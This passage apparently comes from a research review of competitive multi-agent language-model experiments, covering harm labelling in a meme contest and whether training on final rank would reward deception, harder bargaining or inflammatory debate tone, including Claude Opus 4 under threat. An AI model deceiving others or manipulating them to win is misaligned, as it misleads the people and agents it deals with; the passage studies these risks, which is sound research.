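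In *MemeEconomy*, GPT-5 sorted the memes into categories before the contest, and three people with Reddit moderation experience checked 600 of the images. Agreement on which were harmful was 94.3%. When Sakib and colleagues examined 380 of the models' choices that had been labelled harmful, they judged 152 genuinely harmful and the other 228 merely edgy. The rates in the table therefore overstate how often the models chose something seriously harmful. The main results in *neuralFOMO* and *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* don't depend on such judgements, because they are based on points and completed tasks.

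### What training on rank might change

A prompted model can look more or less harmful than it would be after training on rank, depending on whether the harm helps it finish higher. In *MemeEconomy*, harmful memes reduced a model's karma, so training on final place should teach it to avoid them. In *Cooperate to Compete*, models would have done better by deceiving more, so training on wins could make them more deceptive. It could also teach them to bargain harder, which helped almost as much as deception.

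The debates are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 used the most inflammatory tone under the threat, and the debaters usually voted it out first. This hints that inflammatory language didn't help, but the model's proposals may simply have been weaker. A better test would change only the model's tone through its instructions, keep the starting positions the same and see whether it won more often, as O'Neill and colleagues did for deception. *ArenaRL* trains a language model on the rank of its attempts, but those attempts have almost no way to damage one another.

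Even this test measures only how much a behaviour helps the first model that adopts it. If training taught all four players to deceive, the average model would win no more often than if none did, but a model that then stopped deceiving might win less often.
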